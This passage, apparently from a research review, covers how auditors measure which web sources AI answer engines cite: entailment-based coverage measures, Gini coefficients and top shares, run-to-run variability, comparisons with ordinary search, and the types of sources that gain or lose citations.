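Despite the name, a higher score means less equal coverage. If three pages have coverage of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the score is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2.

Coverage Parity measures whether some kinds of source consistently get more coverage than others across many answers. For each kind of source, the researchers average the differences p − p̄, keeping the plus and minus signs. They then drop the signs and average the results over all the kinds. Suppose one blog is 0.3 below the average in one answer and another blog is 0.3 above it in the next. Equal Coverage registers unevenness both times, but the blogs' average difference is zero. If blogs are 0.3 below the average every time, the differences don't cancel out, and Coverage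 Parity detects the pattern.

Li and colleagues chose coverage because documents often repeat one another. An older rule, proportional representation, requires a summary to draw its content from each group in proportion to the group's share of the documents. If most reviews of a hotel praise the view, a summary might have to mention the view twice. Under a coverage measure such as Equal Coverage, one sentence about the view counts for every review that mentions it. Li and colleagues had people judge 25 summaries on which the two rules disagreed, and the judgements fitted Equal Coverage better in 17.

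This solution has a drawback for measuring exposure. If three shoe pages all recommend trying shoes on in a shop, one sentence covers all three, although the model may have taken the advice from only one page and a reader may notice only one link.

Equal Coverage also gives a perfect score when an answer cites only one source, because that source's coverage is the average. Huang and colleagues therefore report average coverage as well. They also point out that neither measure accounts for merit. A page may have low coverage because the engine overlooked useful material or because the page contained little of it.

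### How entailment models judge attribution, and where they err

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. Kim and Diaz, Dehghan and McDonald, Li and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all use the same entailment model for their main results. It is RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, further trained on pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Any systematic error in this model therefore affects all four studies.

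Measured exposure depends heavily on how much of the output researchers compare with a document at once. Kim and Diaz run one check per document, asking whether it supports the whole output. That can work for a short output such as a category label. Dehghan and McDonald apply the same check to generated encyclopedia articles. The real versions of these articles average between 65 and 252 words, depending on the topic. A document that supports only half of such an article would probably count as unused. Splitting the answer into claims, as Huang and colleagues do, avoids this problem but adds a step that can introduce errors.

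Chunk length also matters. Li and colleagues tested how often the entailment model could find any source document for a sentence in a summary by GPT-3.5. It found one for 87.6% of sentences with 100-word chunks but for only 71.6% with 400-word chunks. Some of the remaining sentences may have been invented, but that can't explain the drop, because only the chunk size changed.

Then the researchers have to combine the chunk scores into one score per page. Huang and colleagues found that answers seemed to favour long pages and neglect those under 200 words. But they score each page by its best chunk, which gives a long page more chances to score well by luck. If an irrelevant chunk had a 5% chance of wrongly passing as support, a page with two such chunks would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match, and a page with twenty would have a 64% chance.

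When Huang and colleagues averaged the chunks instead, on a smaller sample, the disadvantage of short pages almost vanished:

| Coverage of short pages compared with the average | Best chunk | Average of chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Search GPT | −0.148 | +0.018 |
| Google AI Overviews | −0.217 | −0.011 |
| Perplexity | −0.145 | +0.007 |

But averaging has the opposite bias, against long pages. If one chunk fully supports a claim and the others are about something else, a two-chunk page scores 0.5 and a twenty-chunk page scores 0.05. So the second column doesn't show that length has no effect. The real effect could lie anywhere between the two columns, and we can't tell where from this study, partly because nobody checked the entailment judgements by hand.

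Replacing the entailment model can also change which systems look fairest. Li and colleagues ranked thirteen language models by Coverage Parity, first with RoBERTa as the entailment model and then with DeBERTa, a similar classifier. The two rankings agreed well on product reviews, with a correlation of 0.87, but were nearly unrelated on one set of political tweets, where the correlation was −0.13.

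Larger models also misjudge whether a source supports a claim. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites results from AttributionBench, which tests this judgment. GPT-3.5 scored only about 80% even after being trained for the task, and most of its errors involved nuanced information. *MedCite* (2025) reports that entailment models built for medicine agreed poorly with doctors. Newer models may do better, but most of the exposure measures described here still rely on RoBERTa.

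Human judgements are an imperfect standard for checking any of these models. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o grade whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support to sentences from 45 systems. Their grades matched in 56% of cases. When people saw GPT-4o's grade first, agreement rose to 72%, though some of them may have deferred to it. Another person regraded 537 of the sentence-passage pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (0.27) than with the first human judges (0.07), but both scores are low on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

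Averages are more reliable than single judgements. When Thakur and colleagues ranked whole systems by their average support, the human and GPT-4o rankings were similar, with a correlation above 0.79. Auditors can therefore be more confident when comparing engines than when telling a publisher that a particular answer used its page.

Even a perfect entailment model would measure only part of what makes a citation good. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer that cites a science-fiction script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the statement, but a physics book would be a better source. They compared an entailment-based score with human ratings of citation quality and found correlations of 0.41 for single statements and 0.22 for whole answers. Their own method, which uses GPT-4o and considers all the retrieved passages, reached 0.73 and 0.67.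 The entailment-based score's correlations were low partly because the raters judged credibility and redundancy as well as support.

*CiteEval* also found that 13% of statements didn't come from the retrieved passages. Most of those followed from earlier statements in the answer, and others came from the model's memory or repeated the question. Entailment scores can penalize an answer for leaving such statements uncited, even when no retrieved page deserves credit.

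The most serious limitation in measuring exposure is that a page can support a statement without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also helped cause the model to write it. A model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from its training and then cite any retrieved page that supports the answer. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. An entailment model would count many of these as supported, since it compares only the finished text with the page. A site that repeats facts that models learned in training could therefore score well on attributed exposure without influencing any answers.

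## How concentrated are AI citations?

Citations are an imperfect record of influence, but outsiders can count them without seeing an engine's logs. Most audits of answer engines therefore collect thousands of answers, extract the links and calculate how unevenly the citations are spread across websites. Some auditors find that AI search relies on a smaller set of popular sites than ordinary search does, and others find the opposite. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in what they count and how they summarize it.

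### Gini coefficients and top shares

To draw a Lorenz curve, an auditor lists the websites that an engine cited, from the least cited to the most. The curve plots the share of all citations that went to the bottom 10% of these sites, the bottom 20% and so on. If every site received the same number of citations, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the numbers, the further the curve falls below the diagonal.

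The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. For n sites with citation counts y₁, y₂, …, yₙ in ascending order, it equals

G = 2(1·y₁ + 2·y₂ + … + n·yₙ) / (n · total citations) − (n + 1) / n

It is 0 when all the sites have the same number of citations and close to 1 when one site out of many has almost all of them. The top-n share is the percentage of citations that go to the n most-cited sites.

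These two measures can move in opposite directions. If an engine cites three domains ten times each, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the top-three share is 100%. If it then cites three more domains once each, the number of cited domains doubles and the top-three share falls to 91%, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.41, which means citations are more unequally distributed.

This happens because auditors usually include only sites with at least one citation. The three newcomers existed all along, but with zero citations they were invisible to the calculation. With all six domains in the pool from the start, the coefficient would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.41. In general, if an engine cites n sites out of a pool of N,

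G over the pool = 1 − (n / N) · (1 − G over the cited sites)

It's hard to say which sites belong in the pool. Including the whole web would push every engine's concentration score close to 1, and it would count irrelevant sites, such as a knitting blog when the question is about running shoes. For comparing engines, one workable pool is every site that at least one of them cited.

Sample size also affects the Gini coefficient, even when the engine's behavior stays the same. Suppose an engine gives half its citations to one encyclopedia and spreads the rest evenly over 50 small sites. In a sample of ten citations, the encyclopedia might get five and five of the small sites one each, for a coefficient of 0.33. In a sample of 1,000, the encyclopedia gets about 500 and each small site about ten, for a coefficient of 0.48.

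Top-n shares are less sensitive to rarely cited sites, but they don't measure the distribution below the cutoff. They also depend on which questions are asked. A top-20 share of 50% would be remarkable over 50,000 questions on every subject, but not over 30 questions about laptops.

### A few news outlets, or many

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, found the same contradiction in real data. The study covers about 24,000 conversations from March to May 2025 on LMArena, where users can vote for the better of two answers. Twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity produced 366,087 citations to 83,533 domains. Yang then focused on the 32,865 citations (9%) to news, which covered 1,795 outlets.

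| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 7,643 | 5,396 | 19,826 |
| Different outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share of the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini, only outlets that the company's models cited | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gini, all 1,795 outlets | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Citations from Google's models are more concentrated than those from Perplexity's by top-20 share, but less concentrated by Yang's Gini coefficients (fourth row). Yang attributes this to Perplexity's long tail of outlets with only one or two citations. The last row applies the pool formula to Yang's figures, counting outlets a company never cited as zeros, and Google's models are then more concentrated on both measures. None of these rows corrects for Perplexity's larger sample, which gave rare outlets more chances to appear.

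Citations from OpenAI's models are the most concentrated on every measure. Reuters received 22.8% of the models' news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%, while Google's most-cited outlet received 4.3% and Perplexity's 3.2%. But news made up only 19% of OpenAI's citations, so Reuters received about 4% of the total.

The two measures also disagree in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), where Perplexity has a higher top-25 share than ChatGPT but a lower Gini coefficient.

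Yang also examined the outlets' political leaning, using a dataset that matches Twitter users with US voter registrations. An outlet counts as left-leaning if mostly Democrats shared its links and right-leaning if mostly Republicans did. Left-leaning outlets received 26.3% of Google's news citations, 23.6% of Perplexity's and 14.5% of OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2% from any of the three, and centrist outlets received nearly all the rest.

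Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias, but the figures lack a benchmark. They don't include what ordinary search would have returned for the same questions, or how many right-leaning outlets had published anything useful on them. American Twitter users are also a doubtful guide to the politics of the Indian, Chinese and Spanish outlets among the most cited.

Users didn't seem to mind which news outlets the models cited. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the political leaning nor the rated quality of the outlets had a statistically significant association with the choice. Users did prefer longer answers. The sample could have been too small to detect a small effect, and users who never looked at the links couldn't have reacted to them. Still, the result gives little reason to expect users to push engines towards a wider range of sources.

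### Hosts, websites and owners

An audit's results also depend on what it treats as one source. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is by a different team from the one that developed the coverage measures. The researchers took 500 English queries that people had typed into Bing, translated them into Chinese, and ran them from Milan in June and July 2026. Baidu, a Chinese search engine, produced too few overviews in English to analyse, which left three settings: Google in English, Google in Chinese and Baidu in Chinese.

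| | Baidu, Chinese | Google, Chinese | Google, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overviews | 410 | 487 | 484 |
| Citations, at most one per host in each overview | 6,154 | 9,053 | 8,061 |
| Different hosts | 443 | 2,843 | 2,677 |
| Share of the most-cited host | 27.1% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.895 | 0.500 | 0.462 |

Baidu's overviews cite 15 hosts on average, against 17 to 19 for Google's, but the same hosts recur more often in Baidu's. The Gini coefficients somewhat overstate the difference in concentration, since Google's hosts appear only about three times each in the sample and Baidu's about 14 times. The most-cited host's share doesn't have this problem, and it is four times as large for Baidu as for Google.

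Li and colleagues counted sources by host, the full name in a web address, so baike.baidu.com (an encyclopedia), zhidao.baidu.com (questions and answers) and baijiahao.baidu.com (a publishing platform) count as three sources. They separated these hosts because users see them as separate services, and they warn that grouping hosts by website or owner could change the results.

Suppose one company owns all three of the domains with ten citations each in the earlier six-domain example. The top share is then 91% when citations are counted by owner, up from 30% by domain, and the Gini coefficient rises from 0.41 to 0.66.

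*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how often AI answer engines cite their owners' domains. Baidu's engine, Wenxin, gave 24.4% of its citations to domains that Baidu owns or is closely affiliated with, 13.7 times the share the same domains received from other companies' engines. ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% to its owner's domains, and Tencent's Yuanbao gave 14.2% to its owner's. An audit that only counts citations by host would miss this, because each company's citations are spread across several hosts.

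Grouping can also hide variety. A video platform or a discussion forum is one domain with one owner, but thousands of people write or film what it publishes. If an engine cites 50 video makers on one platform, a count by domain shows one source with 50 citations. Whether that counts as concentrated depends on whether the concern is the power of platforms or individual authors' chances of being cited.

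### How far to trust a single run

Engines often cite different sources when someone repeats a question. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, measured this by asking four engines 32 questions in German from servers in Switzerland between late January and March 2026. The questions covered phone and internet plans, selling a home, laptops and running shoes.

| | Google AI Mode | Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
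|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, average of the four subjects | 0.782 | 0.723 | 0.684 | 0.671 |
| Overlap in sources between two runs within 24 hours | 32% | 51% | 23% | 28% |

These Gini coefficients aren't comparable with the 0.46 and 0.50 for Google's overviews in the Baidu study. Schulte and colleagues asked the same questions day after day, and repetition alone raises the coefficient, because a site that an engine always cites accumulates dozens of citations while a site that appears once stays at one.

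Overlap here means the number of sources two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 34% to 42% between consecutive days, depending on the subject. Schulte and colleagues interpret 35% overlap as about 65% of sources changing overnight, which overstates the turnover. For example, if two answers cite seven sources each and share four, their overlap is 4/10, or 40%, although more than half of each list is the same.

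They then asked each question up to ten times in quick succession. The overlap between runs less than 24 hours apart was 32% to 43%, almost the same as the overlap between days. So most of the daily change probably comes from randomness in the engine rather than from news or updates to the index.

A single run therefore gives a poor estimate of how often an engine mentions a brand or cites a source. For brand mentions, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the ten-run average) was 0.37 after one run and 0.08 after seven. Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs for brands and eight for sources.

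That advice is too optimistic. The seven runs came from the same ten that served as the true value, so they were bound to resemble a total they mostly made up. The paper says its errors are a lower bound. If runs are independent, a single-run error of 0.37 falls only to about 0.14 after seven fresh runs, and getting below 0.10 takes about 14.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, tested the recommendation on a harder task. They sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each from two countries in July 2026, and recorded the items the answers listed, such as products or treatments, rather than the pages they cited. Two answers to the same request named different first items 32% of the time.

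In about seven out of ten cases, the item that most often came first led the runner-up by 40 percentage points or more, and eight runs were nearly always enough to identify it. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough only about half the time, and 25 runs were enough 60% of the time. The right number of runs therefore depends on the size of the lead, which isn't known in advance.

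This randomness matters less for an engine's overall concentration, because errors partly cancel out over thousands of questions. But a single run can be misleading about an individual question. Suppose an engine cites one page per answer, choosing between shoe pages A and C with equal probability. Each page gets half the exposure over many requests, but any one answer gives all of it to a single page.

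### Is AI search more concentrated than ordinary search?

Two large comparisons seem to have opposite results. Zhang and colleagues compared six answer engines with Google and Bing, using trending US search terms from the summer of 2025, questions related to those terms, and a set of controversial questions. All six answer engines had a lower Gini coefficient than the first pages of Google and Bing, so their citations were spread slightly more evenly across domains.

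Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, concluded that AI search favours big sites. They ran 11,372 queries through Google in 2024 and 2025, simulating searches from up to 243 countries, and collected 2.8 million sets of results. Where a page contained both an AI Overview and ordinary results, they compared the two. The overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most popular domains and less often to the rest, including the long tail beyond the top million. The text of the overviews was also less varied. (They cited fewer left-leaning and more right-leaning sources than the ordinary results did, which is the kind of benchmark that Yang's figures lack.)

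Both findings could be right, because they measure different things. For example, an engine that cited each of the world's 1,000 busiest sites equally often would have a Gini coefficient of 0 but no long tail. Each finding also has weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues tested the differences by resampling their queries 1,000 times, and only some of them held up.

| Engine | Citations collected | Gini significantly lower than | Median popularity rank of cited domains |
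|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 62,420 | Google and Bing | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 182,541 | Google and Bing | 3,805 |
| ChatGPT | 206,590 | Google only | 713 |
| Perplexity | 280,699 | neither | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 414,524 | neither | 1,809 |
| Copilot | 1,029,015 | neither | 3,912 |

The three engines with a significant difference also have the fewest citations. A small sample lowers the Gini coefficient by itself, as in the encyclopedia example, and resampling doesn't correct for this because each new sample preserves the imbalance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that low citation counts explain part of the result for Grok, which seldom cited anything, and Gemini, which cited nothing in 38% of its responses.

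Another problem is that each engine's coefficient covers only the domains it cited, so the many domains that Grok never cited don't raise its coefficient. If all the coefficients were calculated over the same pool of domains, they would rise most for the engines that cite the fewest, possibly enough to reverse the ranking.

Citing fewer sources per answer can also make an engine look more concentrated. Suppose an encyclopedia ranks first for 50 of 100 questions, and every other result comes from a different site. On pages of ten results, the encyclopedia has 50 of 1,000 places, or 5%. An engine that uses the same ranking but cites only the top result gives it 50 of 100 citations, or 50%. Real engines do tend to cite high-ranked results. When a domain that an answer engine cited also appeared in Bing's results for the same query, it ranked first 23% of the time. A fairer test would compare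 an engine's citations with the same number of top results from ordinary search.

Aral and colleagues' finding that overviews contain less of the long tail than ordinary results is weaker than it sounds. They measured popularity with a list of the million domains that devices on Cisco's network look up most often, and counted every domain missing from the list as long tail. According to their supplement, 23.3% of the overviews' domains were missing, compared with 21.2% for ordinary results, which suggests that overviews contain slightly more of the long tail.

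The two results may differ because the main analysis averages the shares for each query and country, while the supplement may pool the totals. If so, the sign of the effect depends on the weighting. Statistical significance is weak evidence here, because tiny differences become significant with 2.8 million sets of results, and these sets are not all independent, since the same queries were run in 243 countries.

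Aral and colleagues measure variety by averaging how far apart pieces of text are in meaning, but they compare sentences from a single overview with snippets from about ten separate pages. Sentences that together answer one question will naturally resemble each other. Overviews still scored as less varied when the researchers paraphrased the results for a quarter of the queries to remove differences in style, and when they repeated the analysis with another language model, but both checks compared the same kinds of text. The result shows that a reader sees less varied text in an overview than on a results page, but that could be true even if both drew on the same sources.

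Other studies of popularity are inconclusive. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that most AI engines cited less popular sources than ordinary search did, and Grossman and colleagues also found that traditional Google search was more likely to retrieve popular sites. But GPT-Tool, an OpenAI system in the 2025 study, typically cited better-known sources than ordinary search did. The domains it cited had a median popularity rank of 1,124, compared with 2,352 for ordinary search.

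The choice of baseline also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median popularity rank of domains was 746 for Google's results, 1,809 for AI Mode and 2,412 for Bing's results, so AI Mode cites less popular domains than Google but more popular ones than Bing. These ranks cover only about half of the domains because the rest aren't on the popularity list.

The studies also used different questions. About nine in ten of Aral and colleagues' queries came from three research collections of general questions, many of which an encyclopedia or a large health site can answer. Trending searches about celebrities and sport lead to recent pages on a wider range of sites. Query type also mattered within a single study, *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which compared four AI systems with Google on 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the best-reviewed airlines. The AI systems' sources overlapped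 little with Google's top ten, but for niche subjects the systems relied on a concentrated set of shared sources.

Both teams collected data in the second half of 2025, so timing can't explain much of the dispute. The age of the data does limit how well either result applies to engines in late 2026. Grok rarely cited anything in the summer of 2025 but averaged 52 citations per question in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, though the two studies used different questions and may have counted citations differently.

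Even with the same data, measured concentration can depend on whether the auditor looks at one person or at everyone together. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied clicks instead of citations, using the browsing records of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of each site's share of visits and adjusts for the number of sites. The index is 0 if all sites receive the same number of visits and 1 if one site receives them all.

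| Concentration of clicks (index from 0 to 1) | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| All households pooled | 0.0055 | 0.0191 |
| Within a household's week, at least 5 clicks from each service | 0.107 | 0.075 |
| Within a household's week, at least 10 clicks from each service | 0.130 | 0.077 |

When all households' clicks were combined, Google's were about three and a half times as concentrated as ChatGPT's. Within the more active households, ChatGPT's clicks were more concentrated, while Shi and colleagues found no difference within households with fewer clicks. This pattern could arise if each household uses ChatGPT to return to a few favourite sites, but the favourites differ between households. Small specialist sites may then do well overall even though each reader sees a narrower selection.

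The evidence doesn't show that AI search in general is more or less concentrated than ordinary search. Answer engines differ from one another much more than AI search differs from ordinary search, and those differences are easier to establish. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, the 20 most-cited domains received 70.8% of Wenxin's citations but 20.5% of those from DeepSeek, another Chinese engine. A small publisher's chances of being cited may depend more on which engine its readers use than on whether they have switched from search to AI.

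### Why headline shares are weak evidence

Firms that sell search marketing often publish a single striking figure, such as a certain forum getting 40% of AI citations. Such a figure can mean several things. Suppose ten answers contain five citations each, and four of the answers cite the forum once. The forum then appears in 40% of answers but receives only 8% of citations. If a chart counts only the ten most-cited sites, including the forum, and they have 20 citations between them, the forum's share becomes 20%.

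Academic papers can cause the same confusion. Yang describes Reuters's 22.8% as a share "of all citations", although it is a share of news citations. Zhang and colleagues put Wikipedia at 41% of Gemini's citations in an analysis that excludes every domain without a rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. Both papers give the right denominator elsewhere, but press releases and charts on social media often don't give one.

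The choice of questions also has a large influence on the results, and a firm may not publish its list. In the study by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, differences between individual prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how stable the answers were, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. Prompts the researchers wrote themselves also gave more stable answers than prompts from existing collections. A firm that writes its own questions may therefore get more stable answers than its customers' real audience would.

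A share for "AI search" as a whole doesn't mean much either. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put the buffalo race Kambala first in every answer, and Perplexity never mentioned it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting content into AI answers, reports that audits consistently find little overlap between the sources of different engines. It concludes that any visibility figure must be reported with the product, search mode and period. A share pooled across engines also depends on how many links each one gives. Perplexity's models supplied 70% of the citations in Yang's dataset, so a pooled share would mostly describe Perplexity.

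Marketing firms also have a commercial interest in the results, because they sell tracking and advice to companies that worry about being left out. Their numbers may still be right, and their data is often more recent than academics' data. *Don't Measure Once* has a co-author affiliated with Aurora Intelligence, the company whose data the study used for its daily measurements. But the paper lists all 32 questions, and its code and processed data are public, so readers can recalculate its Gini coefficients.

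## Which kinds of sources gain and which lose?

Concentration figures show how unevenly engines spread their citations, but not which sources gain or lose. To find out, auditors sort the cited pages by type, such as encyclopedias, forums or domestic newspapers, and compare each type's share with a baseline, ideally the ordinary search results for the same questions. This comparison can show that a type of source has lost share, but not that the loss is unfair, because the pages that replaced it may answer the question better. To test for unfairness, an auditor needs pages that are equally useful and differ only in one trait, such as their language or owner, and few audits have them.

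### Encyclopedias and forums

In a study published in March 2026, Huang and colleagues ran 11,000 real Google queries through several systems, including ordinary Google search, AI Overviews, and "Search GPT", their name for OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model with web search turned on.

| Share of citations or results | Google search | AI Overviews | Search GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference sites | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
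| Social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| News | about 2% | about 2% | 7.2% |
| Government and institutions | 7–9% | 7–9% | 7–9% |

Reference sites made up a much larger share of citations in Search GPT than in Google search, and about the same share in AI Overviews. Wikipedia was the most-cited site in all three, but it appeared for fewer queries in the AI engines. It appeared for 81% of queries in Google search, 49% in Search GPT and 28% in AI Overviews. A typical Search GPT answer has three links, compared with nine or ten on a Google results page, so any one site has fewer chances to appear.

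Huang and colleagues then measured how much of each answer the cited pages supported. Wikipedia pages supported more of the claims than the average page cited in the same answer, by 2.6 percentage points in Search GPT and 5.4 in AI Overviews. In AI Overviews, pages from forums such as Reddit scored 22.1 points below that average. The average page supported about 45% of the claims, so a forum page supported roughly half as many as the average page.

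Huang and colleagues conclude that the biases compound, since AI Overviews cite forums less often than ordinary search lists them and then use less of what they cite. The results could also have causes other than bias. An engine may cite a Reddit thread for one runner's experience with a shoe and an encyclopedia for most of the facts. Forum posts are often short, and the scoring method makes short pages appear underused. The queries were also mostly factual, which suits an encyclopedia. A better test would give the model the same advice as both a forum post and a reference article, and record which version it used.

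Different questions favor different sources. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* covers 120 questions, half of them about products or personal experience, put to ten engines in March 2026. Reddit was the most-cited site on both Google's AI search and Grok. On average, about eight of an engine's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish, so frequent citation doesn't imply that an editor has checked the page.

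Wikipedia's share of citations also varies by product. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026, *Sources of Truth*) put 20 English questions about mental health to three free products in June and July 2026. Wikipedia received 6.1% of ChatGPT's citations but at most 0.5% of those from Perplexity and AI Overviews.

### Popular and official sites

Google's services use largely different pages for the same query. On 7 and 8 December 2025, Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google search, with its AI Overviews, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each service returned about nine pages per query. On average, an overview's pages overlapped with the ordinary results by 18%, or about three shared pages, and with Gemini's pages by 11%, or about two. Two runs of AI Overviews on the same query overlapped by 66%, so randomness doesn't explain these differences.

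Low overlap isn't in itself a sign of unfairness. In a sample of 100 queries, Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than they typically did with either AI service's sources.

The differences do have a direction, and popular sites lose, especially at the top of the list:

| | Google search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources from the 1,000 most popular domains | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
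| First-ranked sources from those domains | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

The top places matter because AI Overviews displayed three sources automatically and hid the rest behind a button or icons. Grossman and colleagues also compared the services query by query, accounting for each site's popularity and subject, and found that both AI services were less likely than ordinary search to use government and educational sites.

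Two other audits report substantial citation shares for official sources, but neither compares those shares with ordinary search, where they might be even higher. Government and public-health sites received 22.6% of the English citations in the mental-health study, and government sites received 33% of citations to the 25 most-cited domains in *Synthetic Sources?*. Studies also label sources differently. *Synthetic Sources?* counts PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers, as government, while Nguyen and colleagues count it as academic.

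Readers may have got worse sources as a result. In a separate set of queries about members of the US Congress and the candidates they had defeated, Grossman and colleagues found that the AI services cited congress.gov less than ordinary search did. Sites with a medium or low credibility rating supplied 10.6% of the sources in ordinary search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. The difference for AI Overviews is small, and the ratings covered only about half of the sources.

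On most other subjects, nobody has checked whether the replacements are worse. A little-known site about running injuries may answer a question about knee pain more directly than a famous health portal. To find out, people would have to rate both the dropped page and its replacement without seeing the sites' names.

### Sites that block AI crawlers

Some sites lose citations by choice. A site can block "Google-Extended" in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, to tell Google not to train Gemini on its pages or use them as sources for Gemini's answers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that appeared regularly in Google search and AI Overviews but never in Gemini. All 21 blocked Google-Extended, so the setting was working as Google describes it.

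AI Overviews also cited blocking sites less than ordinary search did, even after accounting for popularity and subject. This is harder to explain because Google says this setting doesn't affect AI Overviews' access. Google might be penalizing these sites, but they may also have other things in common, such as paywalls that leave less text to summarize. Auditors could test these explanations by following sites that change the setting and comparing them with similar sites that don't.

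Blocking also affects which company's users see a source. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions between 9 and 22 February 2026, all based on same-day BBC News reports. Grok attributed 28.5% of its answers to the BBC, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each attributed 0.2% or less.

The BBC restricts AI crawlers, and Suzgun and colleagues think that much of the gap is probably due to differences in how far companies comply with those restrictions. Relevance can't explain the gap, since every question came from a BBC article. Claude never cited the BBC but still chose the right answer 90.4% of the time, so it cited other outlets that carried the same facts.

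### The engine owner's own sites

Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited google.com and youtube.com for more queries than ordinary Google search did. Google owns both sites and the search engine used as the baseline, so if ordinary search also favours Google's sites, the comparison would understate any favouritism in AI Overviews.

Rival engines are another baseline for judging Google's citations to itself, since they gain nothing from sending readers to Google. The results are mixed. In the mental-health study, YouTube received 7.7% of AI Overviews' citations, while all social and video sites together received at most 1.5% of ChatGPT's or Perplexity's. But YouTube was Perplexity's most-cited site in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, and google.com appeared in 25% of Search GPT's answers to travel queries, probably because of Google's maps and travel pages. So at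 least some of Google's citations to itself probably reflect useful content.

The evidence of self-preference is stronger for Wenxin, Doubao and Yuanbao, the Chinese engines whose heavy use of their owners' sites *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* measured. The other nine engines cited the same sites far less:

| Engine and owner | Share to owner's sites | Same sites on other engines | Ratio | Lowest possible ratio against Chinese engines |
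|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 24.4% | 1.8% | 13.7 | 4.8 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 25.9% | 1.9% | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 14.2% | 2.3% | 6.3 | 2.3 |

The published ratios, in the fourth column, exaggerate the preference because four of the ten engines serve the English-language web and rarely cite Chinese sites. The last column roughly corrects for this by assuming that those four never cited the owner's sites, which makes the Chinese engines' share as high as the data allow. Even with this correction, each engine cited its owner's sites at least twice as often as its Chinese rivals did.

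Rival engines may also be unable to read an owner's pages. Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, received 20% of Wenxin's citations and none from the other nine engines. A technical barrier or a company policy is a more plausible explanation than nine engines independently finding every Baijiahao page useless. If so, Wenxin's high share would partly reflect its access to pages that others can't use. When an author has posted the same article on several platforms, auditors could check which copy an engine cites. If it kept choosing its owner's copy while the others were equally accessible, relevance and quality couldn't explain the choice.

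### Pages written by AI

Human authors now also compete with pages written by language models. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. The engines cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. The detector Pangram flagged about 16% of those as AI-generated.

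The reported share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is understated and isn't comparable with the overall 16%, because its denominator includes pages whose text the researchers couldn't read.

Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 or on 200 new AI texts. It missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI content, assuming AI wrote all of them. If it had the same miss rate on the cited pages and no false alarms, about 23% of those pages would be AI-written.

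This doesn't show that AI-written pages benefit from answer engines. The audit didn't include ordinary search results for comparison, and Google's first page may contain just as many AI-written pages. AI text also isn't necessarily bad, and some of the flagged pages came from PubMed Central. An audit of quality could compare the factual accuracy of the flagged pages with that of human-written pages the engine found but didn't cite.

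Only 2.9% of the pages flagged as AI-written came from the 25 most-cited domains, and the rest came from less-cited sites. An engine that cites more of these sites to help small publishers could therefore also cite more AI-written text, unless it checks the pages it adds.

### Domestic news

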